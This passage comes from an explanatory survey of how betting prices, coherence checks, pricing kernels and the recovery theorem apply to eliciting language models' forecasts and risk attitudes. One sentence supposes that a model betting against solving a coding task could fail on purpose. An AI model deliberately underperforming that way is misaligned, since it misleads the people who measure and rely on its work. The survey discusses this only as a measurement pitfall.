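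Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to have more accurate ones. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). The models' rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the guaranteed profit from betting against the most incoherent model was almost a hundred times that from betting against the most coherent. Some models may also have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their Brier scores.

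Questions that linked two stocks or two days increased the contradictions. Adding 16 joint events, each about both stocks at once, to the separate questions on the two stocks raised GPT-OSS-120B's average profit by 0.0024. Some increase is expected because a trader with more bets to choose from can never do worse. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets with the same number of events. The profit was about 0.001 higher when the joint events added up exactly to one of the single-stock events than when they didn't. The equivalent comparison for two days gave a difference of 0.002.

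Remarks with no bearing on the forecast could increase GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar tried seven, and most made it significantly worse, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a mention of a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases came from remarks that the user felt optimistic about the stock and that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%". The gut feeling probably increases incoherence by pulling every answer towards 70%. If the probabilities of an event and its opposite each rise from 0.50 to 0.55, they add up to 1.10 instead of 1.

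Relevant information didn't always help. A table showing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more coherent, but telling the model to count those frequencies itself and start from them made the forecasts much less coherent. A news headline about the company also made them less coherent.

Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the contradictions, leaving about as much inconsistency as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced the contradictions, but pairing less closely related events made them worse.

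Randomness played only a small part in the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way in all five runs, so averaging the runs made the forecasts only slightly more coherent. Andrews and Sarkar tested these variations only on GPT-OSS-120B and only with stock returns, so other models and subjects may behave differently.

### Checking one rule at a time

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had already used a trader's guaranteed profit to score forecasts on politics, economics and other news. They tested ten rules separately, for example that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, or that two wordings of a question get the same answer. Andrews and Sarkar's linear program instead covers every constraint that the rules of probability imply for a set of events.

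Paleka and colleagues' trader deals with a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic formula, so the trader profits more from an error when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite add up to 1.1, and give a profit of about 0.01. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is also off by 0.1, but they give a profit of nearly 0.06. If a profit above 0.01 counts as a failure, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the tests that paired a question from a forecasting website with its opposite, and 56% of those that paired one with a paraphrase.

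Some rules predicted accuracy better than others. One of the best was that the probability of A times the probability of B given A should equal the probability of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the rule that the probabilities of A and not-A should sum to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies this second rule but violates the first, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

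### Testing choices as well as probabilities

A model could state coherent probabilities and still make choices that don't fit them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) therefore proposes two further tests that use a model's purchases.

The simpler test checks whether some set of preferences could explain what a model buys as prices and budgets change. If the model buys basket A when it could have afforded basket B, its choice shows that it ranks A at least as high as B. Economists' *generalized axiom of revealed preference* forbids circular choices, such as later buying B when A would have cost less. Sydney Afriat proved that purchases obey this rule exactly when they maximise some utility function.

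The more demanding test, based on a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, applies to bets. It asks whether a single set of credences and a single, risk-averse attitude to money could explain all of an agent's bets together. Suppose a model can buy tickets on a wet holiday and on a dry one:

| Budget | Price of a wet ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Wet tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
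|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 12 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 14 | 24 |

These purchases pass Afriat's test. The second basket would have cost 18 at the first prices, which exceeds the budget of 10, so it wasn't an option when the model bought the first. But a risk-averse bettor buys more of the higher-priced ticket only if its event seems likely enough to justify the price. The first purchase therefore requires a credence in a wet holiday of at least 0.60, and the second requires one of at most 0.40. An agent who values money differently in wet and dry weather could make both purchases, and Echenique and Saito have a version of the test that allows for this.

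Andrews found no published use of the Echenique–Saito test on language models. Afriat's test has been used on some, and GPT-3.5 scored close to perfect in an experiment with two goods and few budgets. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, point to evidence that the usual score for how close choices come to passing depends heavily on the experiment's design. People often fail the test. In the data Aguiar and Kashaev use, only 20 of 154 people made 50 choices without a violation. A model that fails may therefore be no less consistent than the people whose preferences economists routinely study.

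### Repairing the prices

If a model's prices contradict each other, an analyst can replace them with the nearest coherent ones, an operation called *projection*. The result depends on what "nearest" means. For the weather prices with 0.7 at strike 2, three common definitions lead to three different distributions:

| Wet days | Bookmaker's own | From the contradictory prices | Smallest total change | Smallest sum of squared changes | Smallest maximum change |
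|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Minimizing the total change lowers the price at strike 2 from 0.7 to 0.6. The other two methods also raise the prices at strikes 1 and 3. All three assign zero probability to two wet days, the number the bookmaker thought most likely. This is because a projection changes the prices only as much as it must, so it stops as soon as the butterfly's price reaches zero. The contradictory prices give no indication of the original 0.4.

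Cohen and colleagues choose the smallest total change because it leaves most prices as they are. That makes sense on an exchange, where the errors often come from a few rarely traded options with out-of-date prices. They also adjust prices more readily when the gap between buying and selling prices is wide. An experimenter could do the same with a language model's prices, but has less reason to think that only a few are wrong, since each may come from a fresh estimate.

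Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extends a known proof that projection, when it minimises the squared changes, lowers the total squared error of incoherent probabilities however events turn out. The number of correct answers can still fall. Suppose a model gives a true statement a probability of 0.6 in one wording and 0.2 in another. Projection changes both to 0.4, which lowers the total squared error from 0.80 to 0.72. But it also moves the model's only correct answer, the 0.6, below one half, so neither answer is now correct.

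Dragonevskiy found that projecting a small model's answers raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases.

Paleka and colleagues built a similar repair into a forecaster based on GPT-4o-mini. For each question, the forecaster generated related questions, answered them all and adjusted the answers to remove contradictions. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

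The repaired answers also depend on which questions the repair groups together. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Repairing the first answer using the second gives about 0.55, and repairing the second using the third gives about 0.65. These two repaired answers still differ, although repairing all three together would have made them equal.

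It is hard to call a heavily repaired distribution the model's belief when so many choices are left to the analyst. GPT-OSS-120B's answers needed to move by only 0.002 on average, so any sensible method would give nearly the same distribution, and if the model has a belief about the stock, the repair would barely distort it. For Mistral Small 3.2, the average was 0.199, so much of the repaired distribution would depend on the analyst's choices. Anyone who publishes a repaired distribution should therefore also report how far the answers were moved.

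### Training away the contradictions

Developers could also try to train models not to contradict themselves. Dragonevskiy penalised a small Qwen model for the profit a trader could guarantee from its answers, while also training it on facts. The median profit from pairs of opposites fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four training runs, the model did no better than chance on simple chains of reasoning, such as working out the order of three things from two comparisons. When training failed, either every answer drifted towards 0.5, or the answers were extreme and agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. Adding a penalty for squared error on statements known to be true or false prevented most of these failures, and eight of ten runs met the standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance.

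Even without this training, a larger Qwen model had almost no contradictions within a single question format. But it was also close to certain about nearly everything, including invented people and places, which makes its consistency less impressive. A model that is sure the holiday will be dry would price every call from strike 0 upwards at zero. Those prices are coherent, like the call prices rounded to the nearest half-unit, and would still be coherent if it rained on all four days.

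### One question at a time or all at once

The simplest way to get coherent answers is to ask for all of them together, as Andrews and Sarkar did with the 14 events. It is less clear what the improvement means. Perhaps the model had a definite view of the stock all along, and separate questions elicited it inaccurately. Similarly, a person might carelessly put the chance of a wet holiday at 40% in the morning and the chance of a dry one at 70% in the afternoon, then correct the mistake on seeing both numbers together.

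Or the prompt may create the view. When it lists all the events together, the model can assign probabilities to the four basic ranges and add them to get the other ten. Coherent answers then show only that the model can add, since they would be just as coherent if it had made up the four numbers on the spot.

An experimenter could test this by putting the same events into several groups. If the model gives a return below −1 about the same probability whether it is asked about that event alone, with three others or with thirteen, it probably has a stable estimate behind its answers. If the probabilities are coherent within each group but differ between groups, each prompt is producing its own distribution. The same test works for the weather calls, with all the strikes included in some prompts and only two or three in others.

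The choice between asking separate questions and asking for the whole distribution at once also depends on what the distribution is for. Most people ask a model one question at a time, and a model ordering deckchairs may never consider the full range of weather. Separate questions may then better predict how the model will behave, even though their answers contradict each other. If the aim is to get the model's best forecast, it is reasonable to ask for the whole distribution at once and judge it by its accuracy.

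Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match its beliefs. A model trained to promote the seaside town could base the price of every bet on the same sunny forecast. Its prices would pass every check for contradictions, even if it ordered stock for the deckchair hire as though it expected rain.

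## Why betting prices mix belief with the value of the payoff

A forecaster can quote coherent prices that differ from their credences, as the ice-cream seller did. Suppose the owner of the town's cinema gives zero to four wet days the credences 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Rain fills the cinema, so the wetter the holiday, the more money the owner has at the end of it. If the owner values money logarithmically, an extra pound is worth twice as much to them when they have £2,000 as when they have £4,000. Dividing the value of a pound in each state by its average value gives the pricing kernel:

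| Wet days | Owner's money afterwards | Credence p | Kernel m | Risk-neutral probability q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £2,000 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| 1 | £2,400 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | £3,000 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | £4,000 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 4 | £6,000 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

For small bets, the owner prices the calls at strikes 0 to 3 at 1.70, 0.85, 0.25 and 0.05. These prices are consistent with each other, and the butterfly prices calculated from them match the last column exactly. An observer who mistook that column for the owner's credences would conclude that the owner expects 1.7 wet days instead of 2.0, and gives a wet holiday a 0.20 chance instead of 0.30.

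### Any credences fit the same prices

Asking the cinema owner for more prices would not help. Take any credences p′ that are above zero in every state and sum to one, and let m′(s) = q(s) / p′(s). Then

p′(s) m′(s) = q(s) in every state s

so an agent with credences p′ and kernel m′ would quote the same price for every small bet on X. For example, someone with credences of 0.05, 0.15, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15 expects 2.3 wet days on average. They would still quote the cinema owner's prices if their kernel were 3, 1.67, 1, 0.6 and 0.33.

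An observer who knows something about the kernel can narrow the range. Suppose a unit is always worth between 0.5 and 1.5 times its average value. The credence in four wet days is then between 0.05/1.5 and 0.05/0.5, or about 0.03 to 0.10. The credence in two wet days could still be anything from 0.27 to 0.60.

### Prices add up only for small bets

The cinema owner's bets are too small to change the owner's wealth noticeably. Larger bets distort prices even when the agent has nothing else riding on the event. Suppose an agent has 10 units of money, values them logarithmically and gives an event a credence of 0.5. The most it will pay for a ticket worth 10 is the price c that leaves its average logarithm unchanged:

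½ log(20 − c) + ½ log(10 − c) = log 10

This means that (20 − c)(10 − c) = 100, so c is 3.82, well below the average payoff of 5. For a ticket that pays 1, the equation becomes (11 − c)(10 − c) = 100, and c is 0.4875. Ten small tickets at that price would cost 4.875, but the agent will pay at most 3.82 for the large ticket, which has the same total payoff.

An approximation shows where the difference comes from. If the stake is small compared with the agent's wealth W,

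price ≈ average payoff − (variance of the payoff) / 2W

Average payoffs add up across claims, but variances generally don't. Ten identical tickets have ten times the average payoff of one ticket but a hundred times the variance. Making every stake ten times smaller cuts the average to a tenth and the variance to a hundredth, so for very small bets only the average matters.

The butterfly formula relies on prices that add up, and large stakes can ruin it. Give the agent with 10 units the cinema owner's credences but no cinema, and ask for its buying price for each call separately. If the calls pay 10 for each wet day above the strike, its prices per unit of payoff are 1.00, 0.72, 0.26 and 0.07 at strikes 0 to 3. The average payoffs are 2.0, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.1. Second differences then give these distributions:

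| Wet days | Credence | Implied by calls paying 10 per day | Implied by calls paying 1 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The large calls imply a probability of −0.18 for one wet day, although the agent's credences are coherent and its attitude to money never changes. Most of the error comes from the call at strike 0. That call might pay nothing, so an agent with only 10 units won't pay 20 for it, however good the odds. With calls a tenth of the size, the implied probabilities are all within 0.02 of the credences.

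In *Dutch books*, Diecidue and Wakker (2002) argue that additivity is the substantive condition in de Finetti's theorem. An agent's preferences are additive if receiving one bet never changes its choice between two others. They prove that an agent who can rank all bets and name a fair price for each one is safe from Dutch books exactly when it prefers more money to less and its preferences are additive. De Finetti emphasised the preference for more money, which hardly anyone disputes.

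Additivity is reasonable for moderate stakes, but people don't always satisfy it. One of Diecidue and Wakker's examples is a gambler who would happily bet $1 on any one of the 37 numbers on a roulette wheel. Betting on all of them would cost $37 and return $36. The first bet makes winning $35 possible, while each further bet only makes it more likely, so the gambler can like each bet on its own but refuse to make all 37 together.

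Call prices alone cannot reveal some failures of additivity. Diecidue and Wakker also study agents who give extra weight to the worst or best outcomes. These agents' prices still add up across bets whose payoffs rise and fall together, as the payoffs of all calls on X do. Suppose a pessimistic agent has the cinema owner's credences and pays the square of its credence for any ticket. Its second differences are 0.19, 0.32, 0.40, 0.08 and 0.01, which look like an ordinary probability distribution. But it would pay 0.09 for a ticket on a wet holiday and 0.49 for a ticket on a dry one, a total of 0.58 for a certain payoff of 1. An experimenter would detect this only by also offering bets that pay more in dry weather.

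### Stakes the experimenter doesn't control

De Finetti dealt with the problem of risk by keeping the bets small. He assumed that with small payoffs one can ignore the curvature of the agent's utility function, and he called this the "hypothesis of rigidity". Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti’s Methods of Elicitation*, found that small payoffs are not enough once one considers everything that affects the agent's fortune. For example, reducing the cinema owner's ticket from a pound to a penny doesn't change the £2,000 the owner will have after a dry holiday or the £6,000 after four days of rain, so the kernel stays the same. Kadane and Winkler therefore add a second condition, that the agent's fortune apart from the bets must be independent of the event.

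In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988), Kadane and Winkler compare three ways of eliciting an expert's probability. With promissory notes, the expert names a price for a ticket. A scoring rule pays the expert according to how close a stated probability comes to the outcome. In the lottery method, the expert chooses between a prize if the event happens and a known chance of the same prize, and the experimenter adjusts that chance until the expert is indifferent.

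If the expert has no other stake in the event, the lottery method gives the right answer whatever the expert's attitude to risk, because both options involve the same two outcomes. The promissory note and the scoring rule also need the payoffs to approach zero. All three methods can fail if the expert has both an outside stake and a curved utility function. For example, the cinema owner, whose credence in a wet holiday is 0.30, would be indifferent between a small-prize bet on one and a lottery with a 0.20 chance of winning the same prize. Nau and McCardle note that people often want probabilities for the very events in which the expert has money or a reputation at stake.

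A language model may not meet Kadane and Winkler's condition, even though it owns no cinema and never receives its winnings, because a prompt can give it an outside stake. A model managing the deckchair hire might treat money as scarcer when it rains, because the business earns less then. Even without such a prompt, a model trained on human writing might imitate the prices of people who stand to lose from bad weather. The condition therefore needs to be tested, even when payoffs are small.

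### When the event changes what money is worth

An event can change how much money matters to someone without changing how much they have. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a political expert who expects a candidate to win but thinks the win would be so disastrous that money would no longer matter. The expert would pay nothing for a ticket on that candidate. From that price, an observer would conclude that the expert gives the candidate no chance.

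Baccelli's main example is a Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Suppose he gives each outcome a credence of 0.5 and would enjoy every pound half as much if she died. He would then pay 2/3 of a small unit of money for a ticket that pays one unit if she survives, and 1/3 for a ticket that pays one unit if she dies.

If her death would instead make him more cautious, so that he then valued x pounds at √x, even how he ranks his bets would depend on the prize. If his credence is 0.5 in her death and 0.1 in an event that can happen only if she lives, he would rather bet on that event when the prize is £100, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × √100. When the prize is £9, he would rather bet on her death, since 0.1 × 9 is less than 0.5 × √9.

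The axioms of Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the standard account of how choices reveal probabilities, rule out the cautious Mr Smith. They can't rule out the Mr Smith who would enjoy money half as much, because he makes exactly the same choices as a man who values money equally whether or not she survives and gives her survival a credence of 2/3. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane discussed this problem in 1990. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only if we assume that money has the same value in every state, and no choice the agent makes can confirm that assumption.

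A newer method has the same limitation. *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency* uses bets on one event to find the sum whose value is midway between those of two others, then checks whether bets on a different event give the same midpoint. The check would detect the cautious Mr Smith, whose midpoint between £0 and £100 is £50 if his wife lives and £25 if she dies. It would miss the Mr Smith who enjoys money half as much, because halving every value leaves the midpoint at £50.

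Savage responded to such cases by treating "£50 and she lives" and "£50 and she dies" as different prizes. Baccelli objects that the theory then requires Mr Smith to rank impossible bets, such as one that delivers "£50 and she lives" if she dies.

Baccelli prefers Karni and Schmeidler's approach, in which the agent ranks lotteries over combinations of a payoff and a state, with the chances stated. For the weather, one lottery might give a 60% chance of "£1 and no wet days" and a 40% chance of "£1 and four wet days". Because the chances are given, the agent's ranking depends only on how much it values a pound in each state. The observer can then divide the prices by the kernel to get the credences. But nobody faces such a choice, since people can't choose which beliefs to have about the weather. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond actual choices.

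This drawback matters less for a language model, whose accepted bets are already hypothetical because nothing is paid. But the experimenter uses bets to avoid relying on the model's self-reports. If the experimenter must ask the model how much it values money when it rains, the inferred credences depend on self-reports too.

A model that bets on its own work can also influence the outcome. Baccelli mentions an archer who can win $100 by missing a target and so has a reason to miss on purpose. A model that bets against solving a coding task could likewise fail on purpose, so its betting price would partly reflect its intentions.

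### Nau's case for keeping belief and value together

Nau and McCardle accept that bets can't separate belief from value, but don't see this as a problem, because the product of the two is enough for making decisions. If a decision changes an agent's wealth by a small amount x(s) in each state, its effect on the agent's expected utility is proportional to Σ q(s) x(s), so the agent's credences affect the decision only through q.

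In their example, a firm can buy a licence to postpone building a plant for a year. Building then will cost 112.32, and the plant will return 180 in good times and 60 in bad. A traded share costs 20 today and will be worth 36 in good times and 12 in bad, and the interest rate is 8%. The share's price implies a risk-neutral probability of 0.4 for good times, since (0.4 × 36 + 0.6 × 12) / 1.08 = 20. The firm would build only in good times, for a profit of 67.68, so the licence is worth 0.4 × 67.68 / 1.08, or about 25.07.

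A manager who thinks good times have a probability of 0.5 should still pay no more than 25.07 for the licence, because the firm could put the same amount towards 2.82 shares, borrow the rest, and get the same payoffs. An analysis that uses the 0.5 probability and discounts at the share's expected return overvalues the licence at 28.20.

*Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities* (Nau, 1995) extends the argument to decisions whose outcomes are not just sums of money. Some small gambles reveal probabilities distorted by the value of money in each state, and others reveal utilities with the opposite distortion. The two distortions cancel, so an observer can find the agent's best decision without knowing its credences or utilities.

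Risk-neutral probabilities also respond correctly to evidence. Nau later showed that an agent can update them by Bayes' rule without identifying its true prior probabilities, as long as it has no interest of its own in the evidence. Suppose a storm warning is three times as likely before a wet holiday as before a dry one. The cinema owner's credence in a wet holiday rises from 0.30 to 0.56, and the price of a ticket rises from 0.20 to 0.43, so the odds triple in both cases. If the kernel stays the same, an experimenter can infer from the change in price how much weight an agent gives to the evidence, even without knowing its credence. For a model, the experimenter could add the warning to the prompt and measure the change, although the extra text might change the kernel too.

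Baccelli objects that Nau gives up on finding beliefs and settles for predicting behaviour. Whether beliefs or behaviour matter more depends on why someone wants the number. The cinema owner's 0.20 is the right figure for the owner's own small bets, but it would be a poor forecast for the deckchair hire business, which is short of money when it rains. A person who asks a model about the weather usually wants a forecast for their own use, so they need p. Someone who wants to predict how the model will order stock may need only q, provided the model values money the same way when ordering as when betting.

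### What a common kernel means

In a market, people trade until their risk-neutral probabilities match. The cinema owner, who is short of money in dry weather, would buy tickets that pay if the holiday is dry from the ice-cream seller until both quoted the same prices. Kadane and Winkler call this result "startling and unreasonable" because it makes an expert's prices depend on other people's beliefs and needs as well as the expert's own. Nau and McCardle compare it to bodies reaching the same temperature, and argue that measurements of q are most reliable when a market is in equilibrium.

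Nothing similar happens between a language model's contexts. One wording might lead the model to answer like the cinema owner, and another like someone who needs money when it rains. If the second persona's kernel is 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 for zero to four wet days, and both personas have the same credences, the first prices the ticket on a wet holiday at 0.20 and the second prices it at 0.40. A trader could buy the ticket from the first and sell it to the second as often as they liked, making a profit of 0.20 each time.

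The butterfly formula breaks down if the wording changes the kernel from one strike to another. Suppose the model's credences never change and its kernel is 1 in every state when it prices the calls at strikes 0, 1 and 3, giving 2.0, 1.1 and 0.1. Only the kernel at strike 2 varies:

| Kernel used at strike 2 | Price at strike 2 | Implied probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 wet days |
|---|---|---|
| Money is worth the same in all weather | 0.40 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 |
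| Money is worth more in the dry | 0.25 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.70, 0.05, 0.10 |
| Money is worth more in the wet | 0.55 | 0.10, 0.35, 0.10, 0.35, 0.10 |

All three sets of prices are coherent, so they would pass a check for Dutch books. But the last two distributions are neither the model's credences nor the risk-neutral probabilities of any persona. If the model priced the calls with strikes 1 and 3 at 0.85 and 0.05, like the cinema owner, and the call with strike 2 at 0.55, like someone who needs money in the rain, the butterfly would cost 0.85 − 2 × 0.55 + 0.05 = −0.20.

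In general, if the outer calls come from kernel a and the middle call from kernel b, then with strikes one day apart

price of the butterfly = q_a(K) + 2 [C_a(K) − C_b(K)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the two kernels' prices for the same call. The density formula divides this difference by h², where h is the gap between strikes, so the result grows without limit as the strikes get closer together, even though the model's beliefs stay the same.

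Using the same set of wordings at every strike and averaging the prices avoids this problem. The average of several risk-neutral distributions is also a risk-neutral distribution, whose kernel is the average of theirs. The same kernel then applies at every strike, but the experimenter still doesn't know what it is.

### Ross's recovery theorem

In *The Recovery Theorem*, Ross (2015) claimed that state prices can be enough to separate beliefs from the kernel. He offered this as a way to find the market's forecast of returns, including the probability of a catastrophe. His method doesn't contradict the two-line proof above, because it uses more prices and assumes that the kernel has a particular form.

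Ross's method needs a price for every move from one state to another. Let A(i, j) be the price, when today's state is i, of one unit paid tomorrow if the state is then j. Ross assumes that

A(i, j) = δ p(i, j) u(j) / u(i)

where p(i, j) is the probability of the move, u is the value of a unit in each state, and δ is the discount for waiting a day. The important restriction is that the kernel depends on the two states only through the ratio u(j) / u(i). Now let v(i) = 1 / u(i). Because the probabilities of all the moves from a given state sum to one,

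Σ A(i, j) v(j) = δ v(i), summing over j

This makes v an *eigenvector* of the table of prices: multiplying the table by v gives v scaled by δ. The proof uses the Perron–Frobenius theorem, as described in QuantEcon's online lecture *The Recovery Theorem*. By that theorem, a table of positive numbers has a positive eigenvector that is unique apart from its scale. The prices therefore determine u, δ and the probabilities.

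Here is an invented example in which each day is either wet or dry:

| Today | Price of 1 unit if tomorrow is wet | Price of 1 unit if tomorrow is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Dry | 0.45 | 0.525 |

The eigenvector is 1 for wet and 2 for dry, since 0.45 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.75 × 1 and 0.45 × 1 + 0.525 × 2 = 0.75 × 2. A unit is therefore worth twice as much on a wet day as on a dry one, and δ is 0.75. The probability of rain tomorrow is 0.6 after a wet day and 0.3 after a dry one. Rescaling the prices in the top row to sum to 1 would have given a probability of 0.75 for rain after a wet day.

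Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2014), in *Misspecified Recovery*, object that real kernels probably don't have the form Ross assumes. A kernel can contain another factor, which they call a *martingale component*. It varies from move to move but averages 1 from any state when weighted by the true probabilities. In the example, suppose the true probability of rain after a wet day is 0.4, and this factor is 1.5 if tomorrow is wet and 2/3 if it is dry. The prices in the top row are still 0.45 and 0.15, so Ross's method still gives 0.6 rather than the true 0.4.

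Such a factor appears when an event has a lasting effect on the value of money, for instance if a second wet day would ruin an ice-cream seller's whole season. Ross's method would then count the extra value of money as a higher probability of rain. According to QuantEcon's *Misspecified recovery*, the method gives the true probabilities if this factor is always exactly 1, but otherwise the recovered probabilities include adjustments for long-term risk. Borovička and colleagues say evidence from asset prices suggests that the recovered distribution differs from the true one, though they think it is still useful for studying how markets price long-term risk.

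### Why bets on one holiday are not enough

Bets on the number of wet days in one holiday provide too few prices for Ross's method. With five states, the full table has 25 prices, just enough to determine 20 independent probabilities, four ratios between the values of a unit in different states, and the discount factor δ. The calls on X give only one row of the table, with the holiday's five possible outcomes as tomorrow's states. Apart from the discount, that row gives four independent prices to determine eight unknowns, four credences and four ratios.

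*Generalized Recovery* (2015) drops Ross's assumption that the probabilities of moving between states stay the same over time. It shows that recovery is possible if the number of future dates with prices exceeds either the number of states or the number of parameters in the kernel. With five states and no simpler description of the kernel, that means at least six dates, but the holiday bets all pay on one date.

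An experimenter could ask a language model for the missing prices. This is easier than in a market, because the experimenter can describe today as wet in one prompt and dry in another, whatever the actual weather. But each row of the table would then come from a different prompt, and Ross's method calculates the value of money by comparing the rows. If the dry-day prompt happened to lower all the model's prices by 10%, the recovered probability of rain after a wet day would rise from 0.60 to 0.64, even though the model's prices after a wet day had not changed.

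## Measuring a model's attitude to risk and correcting for it

An experimenter can't tell from bets on one holiday how much of a price reflects belief and how much reflects the value of the payoff, but can study the value separately by stating a gamble's odds in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to judge them. If the model's choices then don't maximize average winnings, the cause must be how it treats money, risk or the stated odds. Several groups have run such experiments, and their results are evidence about whether a model has a single pricing kernel that an experimenter could measure once and remove from its other prices.

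### Risk aversion in investment choices

In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary). The models had to answer with a single letter. For the seven models that reveal their token scores, Buchanan and Foster treated each letter's score as a measure of how much the model valued that portfolio. For the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they inferred the values from repeated choices. They then fitted the formula

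value = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. If β is zero, only the return matters, and a positive β means that the model dislikes risk.

All twelve models had a positive β, ranging almost fourfold from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. For example, one portfolio might return 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. With Qwen's β, the formula gives them values of 4.6 and 6.9, so Qwen should choose the riskier one. With Ministral's β, the values are 3.6 and −1.4, so Ministral should choose the safer one.

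The models never favoured a portfolio that had both a lower return and a higher risk. Their rankings were also mostly consistent. When they preferred A to B and B to C, eleven models preferred A to C at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86% of the time.

The strength of a preference was much less stable than its direction. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others should not affect the choice between those two, but it did for every model. Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.122, on a scale where 1 means no effect, corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds of choosing one of the two over the other. The best score, 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, corresponds to a change of about 17%.

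The order of the options mattered most in close decisions. The models whose scores are available picked the same position in both orders 42% of the time when the two portfolios were about equally good, compared with 14% when one offered a higher return for more risk.

### Gains, losses and weighted odds

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes three ways people depart from maximizing their average winnings. The value of a gain grows more slowly than its amount, losses count for more than equal gains, and people give some probabilities too much or too little weight. In a common version, a gain of x is worth x^σ and a loss of x is worth −λx^σ, where σ is the curvature and λ is the loss aversion. When λ is 1, equal gains and losses count the same.

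Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, fitted this theory to seven models. They used 35 pairs of lotteries that economists had designed for people, and offered each pair 256 times. The theory's predictions of how often Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B would choose each lottery were off by an average of 0.33 and 0.26, which is little better than guessing. Llama 3.1 8B had been among the most consistent models in Buchanan and Foster's tests, so a model that makes orderly choices between portfolios may not do so between lotteries.

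The other five models had similar curvature, with σ between 0.43 and 0.60, but their loss aversion ranged from 0.01 to 4.0, compared with 2.63 in the human study that supplied the lotteries. The models also weighted probabilities very differently. In the fitted curves, a stated 30% chance has a weight of about 0.33 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 0.04 for GPT-5-Mini.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) found far less variation in loss aversion. Nine models chose between a sure sum and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, with gains and losses of £0.20 to £12. The estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 in people. Five of the models mostly chose the option with the higher average winnings, taking the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average was higher and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. When the averages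 were equal, most models preferred the sure sum. GPT-4o-mini fit neither pattern and took the gamble more than half the time even when its average was lower.

Marks and Vollberg also had models rate how good or bad each gain or loss would feel. When each outcome had its own prompt, the ratings rose steeply for small sums and then levelled off, and most models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. For the two models tested in every condition, putting all the outcomes in one prompt made the ratings almost proportional to the money. An experimenter who used these ratings to measure value would therefore get a kernel that depended on how many outcomes the prompt listed. The ratings also did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the sums of money did.

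### Whether a model has one kernel

These studies disagree about how cautious models are. Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion everywhere, whereas *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that in many cases models seem to treat the amount of a good as its utility, which means maximising the average amount. The tasks differ in so many ways that both findings could be right.

Changes in wording within one experiment give stronger evidence against a single kernel. When Buchanan and Foster rewrote the portfolio question as a compact table, β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly risk-neutral, and from 0.0114 to 0.0043 for Ministral. Letting four models reason before answering lowered β for two and raised it for two. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings. A few models may thus have a stable attitude to risk on one kind of question,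 but in general a kernel, like a price, is specific to an instance. It should be measured with prompts as close as possible to those used for the bets.

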